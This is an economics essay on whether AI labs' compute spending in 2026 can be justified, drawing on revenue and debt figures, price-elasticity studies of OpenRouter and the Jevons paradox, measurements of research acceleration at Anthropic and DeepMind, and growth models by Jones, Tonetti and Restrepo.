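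At the end of September, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, so most of the money for its spending commitments has to come from sales it hasn't yet made. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the coming year's level.

### How much revenue would a trillion dollars need?

The labs rent most of their compute, so their accounts leave out much of what its owners spend to build it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI and Dylan Patel both put the total for AI at about $1 trillion. Exponential View, a research newsletter that You and Bye cite, estimated the whole generative AI industry's annualised revenue in June at about $175 billion.

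The $1 trillion buys chips and buildings that last for years, so comparing it directly with $175 billion would be misleading. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion builds 26 GW, which costs $224 billion a year to own and run. If a third of that compute goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, their share of the cost is $75 billion a year. If both companies have Anthropic's ratio of other costs to compute costs, they need $117 billion a year in revenue on top of today's to cover the total.

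The result depends on how long the chips last:

| Chip life | Yearly cost of $1 trillion of sites | Extra revenue the two labs need | Growth from $130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $342 billion | $179 billion | 138% |
| About 5½ years | $224 billion | $117 billion | 90% |
| 7 years | $184 billion | $96 billion | 74% |

The labs would therefore have to nearly double their revenue in the first year or so after the new sites opened. If their revenue kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as it has recently, they would do so with some room to spare. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate but OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, their combined revenue would rise by about $104 billion, slightly less than needed.

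This is only a rough test. It leaves out OpenAI's present losses, which at the third-quarter rate would add $44 billion a year to the revenue required. But part of the $1 trillion pays for land, leases and power contracts that later sites will use. OpenAI could also reduce its losses by cutting research, though it would probably lose customers later as a result.

The remaining two thirds of the new compute would cost about $150 billion a year, and its revenue is much harder to trace. Meta, for example, earns its return from better advertising, without selling tokens. The industry's token revenue is therefore too narrow a measure for judging this part of the spending.

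### The Bank of England's warning

Much of this construction now depends on debt. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that AI-related bond sales by the hyperscalers would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is around 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It equals about 44 per cent of the capital spending that Axios reported.

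The Bank of England put the potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. This counts existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Faisal (2026) stresses in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the figure isn't an estimate of losses. A company with a ten-year lease, for example, will lose money only if the site earns less than the lease costs.

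The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google and Anthropic are an example of this circularity. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, which has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Google could lose money on both its stake and the hosting contract, and anyone who had lent to Google because of that contract could lose money too.

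Debt changes who loses money if a data centre is worth less than it cost to build. Suppose a company borrows half of the $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, and the site turns out to be worth $15 billion. The owners lose their entire $19 billion, and the lenders lose $4 billion if they have no claim on the company's other assets. The Bank's warning is about how such losses would spread, and its figures don't show whether AI companies have overinvested.

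### Why the spending could be justified

Anthropic has already gone from large losses to an adjusted profit. According to Epoch AI, its optimistic projection in December 2025 was that it would lose $5.2 billion that year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The projected loss was 116 per cent of revenue, slightly worse than OpenAI's margin in the third quarter of 2026, although the two measures of loss differ. An investor who turned Anthropic down because of that ratio would have missed a roughly ninefold rise in its annualised revenue.

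Customers seem to get much more value from AI models than they pay for. Dylan Patel cites Jane Street, a trading firm that uses the models to make money in the markets, and Meta, which uses them to improve its advertising. If he is right, the labs could raise prices and still keep some customers, and revenue from new uses could continue to fund new compute. You and Bye add that sales would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted the existing ones. They think that if the two labs pass $300 billion in combined annual revenue within a year, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops there.

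Buying too little compute is expensive too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in December 2025 that some competitors "pull the risk dial too far". But in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argued that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would pay for its caution. Anthropic rented expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which supports this argument.

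A lab with too much compute could sublet it if others still wanted it. Dylan Patel said in August that almost anyone could rent chips at $10 to $15 million per megawatt, run a free Chinese model such as Kimi on them and earn more than the rent.

### Why it could be too much

Subletting spare compute may already be getting harder. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold NVIDIA servers and falling rental rates. A single lab that orders too much compute can sublet the excess, but this doesn't work when several labs have over-ordered at once and are all trying to rent it out.

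AI companies could collectively buy more compute than their revenue can support, even if each company's plan is sensible. OpenAI and Anthropic are each buying compute for a future in which they win a large share of the market. If they compete for the same customers, they can't both earn all the revenue they have planned for, but both have signed contracts for the compute.

Competition could also mean that users get most of the benefits. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, around 5 per cent of the earlier quarter's sales. OpenAI's rapid growth that quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts. If prices keep falling, AI could become very valuable to the economy while the companies that paid for the chips never earn their money back.

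Safety concerns may also limit revenue. Dylan Patel noted in August that the labs were holding back their best models. Compute spent on an unreleased model brings in no sales directly, and competitors can meanwhile catch up with the models the lab does sell.

There is more reason for caution about OpenAI than about Anthropic, and about commitments that run into the 2030s than about chips already in use. Anthropic's results show that a lab can cover a large compute bill, but not that customers will pay for several times as much compute from two labs at once. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is the first real reason to doubt that they will.

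But a wave of losses might free up less electricity than one would expect. Running a finished site accounts for only about a tenth of its yearly cost, so rents could fall by more than 80 per cent and owners would still have reason to keep the chips on. Bankruptcies would halt new construction, and with it the growth in AI's demand for power, but new owners could buy the existing sites cheaply and run them until the chips wore out.

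## When AI becomes cheaper or more capable, does demand for compute rise?

AI can become cheaper because companies have built too many data centres or because engineers have found ways to do the same work with less computation. Greater efficiency reduces the electricity needed for each task, but it can increase total use. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons described how coal consumption rose sharply after Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given job. Fortune (2026) reports one economist's view that AI is repeating this pattern, because the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023 while spending on language models has risen.

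Progress in AI lowers the demand for compute by reducing the computation each task takes. It also raises demand, because more tasks become worth doing and labs find more research worth running.

### When saving energy raises energy use

A company will use AI for a job if the result is worth at least as much as the tokens cost. Suppose it has 100 jobs a day worth at least $1 each, and 214 worth at least 50 cents. If AI costs $1 a job, the company will use it for 100 jobs a day, and if the price halves, for 214. The price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity when the price falls by 1 per cent, is 1.1 here, because halving the price multiplies demand by 2.14, which is 2 to the power of 1.1.

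Call the energy per token e and the elasticity ε, and suppose that the price of a token moves in proportion to e. The number of tokens that customers buy then varies as e^(−ε). Total energy is that number multiplied by e, so:

**Total energy varies as e^(1 − ε)**

Halving the energy per token has these effects:

| Elasticity | Tokens | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 0.78 | +72% | −14% |
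| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.1 | +114% | +7% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Customers would save 50 per cent of the energy if they used the same number of tokens as before. At an elasticity of 0.78, they use more tokens and save only 14 per cent. This extra use is the rebound effect. When the elasticity is above one, the extra tokens use more energy than was saved, so total energy use rises. This is the Jevons paradox.

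The formula works for progress that reduces chip time and energy together, as better software usually does. It fails badly for a chip that draws half the power but otherwise costs the same and does the same work. Electricity is only about 7 per cent of the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, so this chip would cut the cost of a token by about 3.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.1, customers would buy 4 per cent more tokens and total energy use would fall by 48 per cent. Total energy use would rise only if the elasticity were above 19.

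A seller can also cut its price by more than its costs have fallen. If the price cut is much larger than the energy saving, customers may buy enough more to raise total energy use, even when the elasticity of demand is far below one.

### What the elasticity studies measured

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Anyone with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it, so several providers often sell the same model at different prices. This let the economists compare prices while holding model quality constant.

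They had 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day, and allowed for differences in speed and in how much text the provider accepted. The estimated elasticity depends on what they compared:

| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All open models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Providers of the same model | 1.08 |
| Providers of the same model on the same day, allowing for each provider's usual popularity | 1.11 |

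The 0.55 estimate is too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides some of the effect of price. The 1.11 estimate avoids this problem, but its standard error of 0.22 makes values from about 0.7 to 1.5 plausible. In the formula, those values give anything from a 20 per cent fall in energy use to a 45 per cent rise.

These estimates also count customers who merely switch providers. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 million more, but 9 million of those come from the other provider. Its own elasticity is 1.1. But total sales rise by only 1 per cent while the average price falls by 5 per cent, so the elasticity of the whole market is 0.2. OpenRouter's software increases this switching by automatically sending some requests to cheap providers.

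For this reason, Demirer and colleagues read an elasticity just above one as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They do not rule out a larger effect over several years, since firms take time to decide whether to use AI and what to use it for.

The 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, no longer mentions the elasticity or the Jevons paradox in its abstract. It puts more weight on the roughly thousandfold fall in the price of a given level of intelligence. A German blog post by asator, *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes the researchers' explanation that firms used the savings to move to more capable models, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly stable. A fall in the price of old models is therefore a poor guide to how much firms will spend.

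Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a thesis at New York University, estimated an elasticity of 0.78 using weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Because individual models almost never changed price, Lisk grouped them into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its cheap ones. But a group's average price falls whenever customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller has cut a price. Lisk tried to remove this effect by predicting each group's price from the number and quality of its competitors.

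Lisk's 0.78 also depends on a guess that the whole market was twice OpenRouter's volume. If it was only 1.5 times, the elasticity rises to 1.10, which is above the threshold of 1 for the Jevons paradox.

Like the 1.11, the 0.78 measures what happens when one seller's price falls. Lisk's coefficients imply that if every price on OpenRouter fell by 1 per cent, total use would rise by only about 0.1 per cent. But this figure is no better a guide to the market, because Lisk fixed OpenRouter's market share at one half in every week, so the data could not show how total use responds to price. The formula requires the elasticity of the whole market over several years, which neither study measured.

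### A better model is a different product

The price elasticity of demand measures how much more of the same product people buy when its price falls. If the product improves, they may buy more at every price, which economists call a shift of the demand curve.

The shift can be large. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, the weakest model would have lost the customer money even if its tokens were free, so no price cut would have made it worth using. Customers could be willing to pay for a model with a third as many errors. A study that compares prices for one model can't detect the demand created by this kind of improvement.

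A modest shift in demand can outweigh the energy saved by efficiency. At an elasticity of 0.78, halving the energy per token lowers total energy by 14 per cent, and a 17 per cent rise in the number of tokens that people want at any given price cancels that saving. On OpenRouter, weekly use rose from 3.2 trillion tokens to 9.9 trillion over the half-year that Lisk studied, although the posted prices of existing models hardly moved. This growth can't all be attributed to better models, because developers were also joining OpenRouter and the number of active models rose from 31 to 51, with some new models cheaper than the ones they replaced.

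A new model often draws most of its early use from an older one. Demirer and colleagues tracked use for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seems to have attracted new use without taking much from others. Total use on OpenRouter rarely jumped at a launch, though it did for Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI. If better models explain much of the long-run growth in use, their effect must be gradual, perhaps because developers need months to build products around them.

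The shift also varies by type of work. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models that scored an average of 0.51 on an index of intelligence, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32, even though much better ones were available. Translators had little use for extra intelligence, so a stronger model would probably have led them to use few additional tokens. Across all work on OpenRouter, models scoring no more than about 0.6 accounted for 90 per cent of tokens, although the best available scored above 0.7.

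### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. A week later, NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors worried that labs would need far fewer chips. Satya Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox on social media and predicted that use of AI would soar.

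AI use did soar in 2025. The electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by half, and OpenAI's capacity more than tripled. DeepSeek's models, which had little use on OpenRouter at the start of the year, reached 20 per cent of its tokens at their peak. Anyone who sold NVIDIA shares expecting demand for compute to fall that year was wrong about demand.

But this doesn't show that cheaper models caused the rise. Cloud companies had ordered many of the year's chips and buildings before R1 was released, and we can't observe how much compute they would have used without it. R1 also made tokens cheaper but used more of them, because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before each answer. A question that had once needed a few hundred tokens might now use thousands. The episode is good evidence against the idea that efficiency quickly reduces total demand, but we can't reliably estimate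 an elasticity from it.

### OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026

OpenAI's price cuts are a better test because their timing and size are known. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company announced on 30 July that it would charge 80 per cent less for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, and 20 per cent less for Terra, its mid-range one. Both had been on sale for three weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models as well as improvements in efficiency.

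Efficiency explains only part of Luna's 80 per cent price cut. OpenAI reported that Sol, its top GPT-5.6 model, had helped engineers cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent and raise the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15 per cent. Assuming Luna's energy per token fell by 20 per cent, an elasticity of 0.78 would raise its token use 3.5-fold and its energy use 2.8-fold. Its energy use would rise at any elasticity above 0.14. A lab that cuts prices by accepting a lower margin can therefore increase energy use even when demand is not very sensitive to price.

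OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* shows how developers responded. OpenAI had already introduced a 50 per cent discount for OpenRouter customers on 27 July, so from 30 July they paid 90 per cent less for Luna and 60 per cent less for Terra than before. Sol stayed at full price. Each elasticity in the table is the logarithm of the growth in tokens divided by the logarithm of the fall in price.

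| Model | Price cut | Growth in daily tokens | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1× | None |

Both elasticities look high enough to produce the Jevons paradox, but they come from models that were less than three weeks old when the discount began. Some of the models' growth would have happened anyway, as it did with Sol. The elasticities also include usage by customers who switched from other models.

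OpenRouter finds that about three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models. But companies can lose share without selling less. Other companies' share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 per cent, while most of them sold more tokens than before (Anthropic was an exception). If their combined sales had stayed the same, this fall in share would mean that OpenRouter's total had grown by 6 per cent and that all of OpenAI's gain was new use. But the market was growing quickly, and rivals might have sold even more without the discount.

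The 50 per cent discount ended on 14 August, which doubled the price that OpenRouter customers paid, but over the following six days they used 38 per cent more Luna and Terra tokens per day than during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models at a discount kept using them, so those who stayed must have included some very large accounts. Six days is a short period, and use may already have been growing during the discount. Still, the increase suggests that a temporary price cut can raise demand even after it ends, because a developer who has built a product around a model has a reason to keep using it when the price goes up.

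Large companies responded differently when prices fell. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending. Between the start of August and early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 38 per cent for OpenAI's models and 22 per cent for Anthropic's. The top 1 per cent of spenders, who account for about 80 per cent of the two labs' enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

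If those companies paid about 30 per cent less per token, they bought about 29 per cent more tokens while spending less overall, an elasticity of 0.7. This estimate is rough because part of the fall in price came from the customers' own choices. Many firms had started to steer employees away from the most expensive models, and frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent. Smaller models probably also use less electricity per token, so energy use may have risen by less than 29 per cent.

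Friar said that OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew by 32 per cent from June to July. This is weak evidence about the effect of the price cuts, because they came at the very end of July and, as Roytburg notes, the growth seems to come from a larger share of the market.

Chip rents give a broader test. When nearly every chip is busy, cheaper tokens can't raise electricity use much until companies build more data centres, so extra demand first raises chip rents. The rent on an H100 rose by 40 per cent between October 2025 and May 2026, while models improved and AI work became cheaper, so demand for compute must have been growing faster than efficiency gains and new chips could meet it. Rents had started to fall by December, which could mean that supply had caught up or that demand had weakened.

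The direct estimates of price elasticity are mostly close to one, and they probably overstate how much the whole market responds to price. Efficiency gains alone would therefore leave energy use roughly unchanged or reduce it. The fast growth in AI's energy use comes more from better models, new users and longer tasks than from cheaper tokens.

### Does faster research need more compute?

Labs use more than half of their compute for research and training, which have no customers and therefore no price elasticity. Demand for this compute depends on how much a lab expects to gain from another experiment, and AI is changing that expected gain by taking over some of the researchers' work.

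If AI agents can think of ideas and write code, a lab might need fewer experiments because it can pick them more carefully, or more because its agents have thousands of ideas to test. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits output.

Suppose a lab's research output depends equally on compute for experiments, K, and on research labour, L. A standard formula for this is:

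**Output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity of substitution**

At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula becomes √(K × L). Now AI agents increase research labour tenfold while the compute for experiments stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output | Extra output from one more unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | 3.3 times as much |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
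| 2 | 4.3 times as much | 2.1 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research output cannot double without more compute, however many agents the lab adds, so the lab would want far more chips for experiments. At an elasticity of 2, the lab can make much more progress by adding agents, but the agents run on chips too. In both cases, another unit of compute for experiments produces more research than it did before the lab added agents. The lab will buy that compute only if it expects the extra research to earn money.

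Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If labs bought much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

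They estimate an elasticity well above one when they count all of a lab's research compute, but close to zero when they count how many experiments the lab could run at the size of the best current models. If a lab has 100 times as much compute but a frontier model also takes 100 times as much to train, the lab can run no more full-size experiments than before.

The choice between these two measures depends on whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. If they do, a lab can test most ideas with little compute, and a shortage of compute need not hold back its agents. If many ideas work only at full size, the agents will spend much of their time waiting for chips. The estimates can't settle this because they cover only four labs and their data end before agents did much research.

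### Two labs, two accounts of acceleration

METR staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

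Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave rates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was 1.4 times the earlier one. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

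Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year. If that is right, a shortage of compute for experiments isn't yet holding Anthropic back much, which fits a high elasticity of substitution better than one near zero.

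Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The tests also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster on these than on messy work.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress showed no significant speed-up. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Decrypt also reported that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

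A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. This may be consistent with the October report. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI's help could be keeping progress steady, and a lab can release models more often without making more progress each year. But Kavukcuoglu gave this account in an interview, so the October measurements deserve more weight.

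Anthropic may have given its agents more of the research than DeepMind has, or the work that agents do well may matter more to Anthropic's models. The two labs' indexes also measure different things, so a steady line on DeepMind's and a steeper line on Anthropic's don't prove that one lab is faster.

Under either account, a lab has reason to buy more compute. If DeepMind is right that compute lifted its best model above the trend, more compute still produces better models. If Anthropic's agents have doubled the pace of its research, it could in principle have kept its old pace and spent less on chips, but a lab that did so would fall behind any rival that used the same agents to go faster. Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments suggest that it does not plan to do this. Agents also need compute to run, and OpenAI reports that agentic work through Codex, its coding tool, now accounts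 for 99.8 per cent of the output tokens its staff use each week.

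## What do economic growth models say about the value of more compute?

In economists' growth models, the value of more compute depends mainly on how easily compute can replace whatever else is scarce. A country with plenty of chips can still run short of nurses, copper or building permits, just as a lab with plenty of AI agents can run short of chips for its experiments.

### Ten times the compute, and nothing else

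The formula for a lab's research output can also describe a whole economy, with compute, C, as one input and everything else, X, as the other:

**Output = (½C^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity of substitution**

The economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Compute then grows tenfold three times, while X stays at one. The "return" is the extra output per added unit of compute when compute increases slightly.

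| Compute | Output (elasticity 0.5) | Return to compute (0.5) | Output (elasticity 2) | Return to compute (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 4.3 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.000002 | 266 | 0.26 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed 2, however much compute the economy has. The return is 30 times smaller than its starting value after a tenfold increase in compute, and about 2,500 times smaller after a hundredfold increase. At an elasticity of 2, output keeps growing and the return never drops below half its starting value.

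Suppose a megawatt-hour of computing initially adds $2,000 of output. After a tenfold increase in compute, with no change in efficiency, a megawatt-hour would add about $1,300 at the higher elasticity and $66 at the lower one. The lower figure is less than half the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour on the PJM grid in early 2026.

In the low-elasticity case, X also becomes far more valuable. After the first tenfold increase, a small increase in X adds 100 times as much output as an equal increase in compute. If electricity can produce more X, for example by running mines or building sites, the next megawatt-hour should go to producing X.

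### Weak links

The case for a low elasticity starts from Baumol's cost disease. When one industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on whatever has improved more slowly. Farming once made up most of the economy and is now a small part of it, while education and health care have grown. Compute follows the same path in the example above if the elasticity is 0.5, with its share of income falling from a half to 9 per cent after the first tenfold increase in compute and to 1 per cent after the second.

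Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, machines take over one task after another, and the tasks people still do can hold back growth. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links", because an economy that needs all of its tasks can produce no more than the scarcest one allows. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of today's GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then:

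**Output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

They set σ at 0.3. The table also shows two higher values:

| Work that machines do infinitely well | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 3.4-fold |
| All paid work | 67% | 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 27-fold |
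| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti treat half of all paid work as work that people can do on a computer. On that assumption, unlimited free mental work would raise GDP by about 19 per cent (18 in the paper), and more compute would add nothing after that.

A ceiling of 19 per cent of GDP is low for an infinite improvement, but it is far above what AI earns now. If the American shares held for the whole world, it would be $22 trillion a year, about 170 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. So even if weak links eventually make extra compute nearly worthless, the next megawatt-hour could still be a good investment in 2026.

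The gains depend heavily on σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but they note that it differs from σ when firms can respond to a shortage of workers by automating more tasks.

Their own history of automation is consistent with a more optimistic view. They estimate that since 1950 American machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came largely from handing tasks over to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital inputs.

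Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, the minimum gap between machine and human productivity growth in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in that scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so growth would continue until it met some limit the model leaves out.

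Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, leans towards the slower path. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes that Jones accepts AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, so the slow forecast doesn't come from doubts about the technology.

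### Would AI remove its own bottlenecks?

Shulman thinks that most arguments of this kind depend on an assumption, often unstated, that AI will fail at some job. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers the claim that great research would still have to wait for marketing, management or entrepreneurship. He replies that people learn to do all three, so an AI that can learn any human job would do them too. He says that several capable economists who at first ruled out explosive growth turned out to be picturing something much closer to current AI.

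Physical work is more likely to be a lasting bottleneck. If nobody could build dexterous robots, Shulman expects that every human worker would end up doing manual work, instructed by an AI system that sees through a phone camera. The number of workers would then limit output. He thinks the economy could still grow a great deal before reaching that limit, because most wages pay for something other than lifting and moving things. He also sees no reason why dexterous robots should remain impossible to build.

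He explains this using standard growth theory. Investors can add factories and machines but not workers, so new machines eventually have too few people to run them and the return on investment falls. If investors can also build workers, this limit disappears, and they keep building until something else runs short.

The two sides disagree less about the theory than it may seem. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth when machines can do every task. But they doubt that machines will be able to do so soon, and give examples of work that people may still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an online essay, likewise traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes the last bottlenecks.

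The robots, mines and construction sites that would remove physical bottlenecks also need power. While physical labor is scarcer than mental labor, a megawatt-hour may add more to output by powering a robot than by running another AI adviser.

### When compute can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI eventually becomes able to do every kind of work with enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as live performance or hospitality, which it doesn't.

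In a simple example of the model, every house needs one unit of design and one unit of building. One unit of compute produces one unit of design, and 100 builders can each complete one house a year. With 100 units of compute, the economy builds 100 houses a year, and more compute doesn't raise that number because all the builders are already busy.

Then someone invents robots that can do a builder's work for four units of compute. Each further house now takes five units of compute, one for the design and four for the building:

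**Houses = (compute + 4 × 100 builders) ÷ 5**

| Compute | Houses without robots | Houses with robots | Builders' share of income with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 280 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,080 | 4% |

With robots, every extra unit of compute adds a fifth of a house, whether the economy has a thousand units or a million, so output grows linearly with compute and no longer has an upper limit. Restrepo proves that this happens under any production function with constant returns to scale (doubling all the work doubles output) once compute can do all bottleneck work.

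Builders still earn a wage because each one saves four units of compute, enough to produce 0.8 of a house elsewhere. Before the robots, when compute was plentiful and builders were scarce, another builder added a whole house. In Restrepo's model, the wage likewise drops when machines take over the last task that only certain workers could do. From then on, wages depend on how much compute people save, and nearly all the gains from growth go to the owners of compute.

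How the value of compute changes as automation advances depends on what limits automation. If AI already knows how to do the work and only compute is scarce, the value of an extra unit declines gradually towards a minimum above zero. If AI can't yet do some essential task, the value can be low and then jump when a discovery makes the task possible, as it did when the robots arrived. Today's return to compute is therefore an unreliable guide to future returns, which could be lower or higher.

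The floor applies to the return on compute together with everything needed to use it. When machines do physical work, Restrepo treats compute as a bundle of computation and energy. In the house example, four of the five units needed for each extra house are used at the building site. The model supports the view that automation could absorb a great deal of energy at a steady return, but much of that energy might be used outside data centres.

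### Science may come first

Restrepo's model also ranks the uses of compute. Production yields goods now, while scientific work makes all later production more effective. In the long run, the best share of compute to devote to science is:

**Share for science = g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β)γg)**

Here g is the growth rate of compute, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, ρ is people's impatience, and γ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year, β is 3 (the value implied by Jones and Tonetti's settings), ρ is 2 per cent and γ is 1, science gets about 22 per cent.

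The economy grows by 13.3 per cent a year when compute is divided between science and production. It would grow by 10 per cent with all compute in production, and by only 3.3 per cent with all of it in science, because no additional compute would be available to put the discoveries to use.

An economy that has not yet made the discoveries its resources allow should devote a larger share of its compute to science at first and reduce that share later. This can delay automation elsewhere. Even if an AI system could do a bookkeeper's job for less than the bookkeeper's wage, society might be better off leaving the job to the bookkeeper and using the chips to look for new materials. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because there will always be more important uses for compute.

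The highest-return use of the next megawatt-hour could therefore be an experiment that earns nothing this year, and inference revenue would not reflect its value. AI labs use more than half of their compute for research and training, which is consistent with this, though they mostly study AI rather than science in general.

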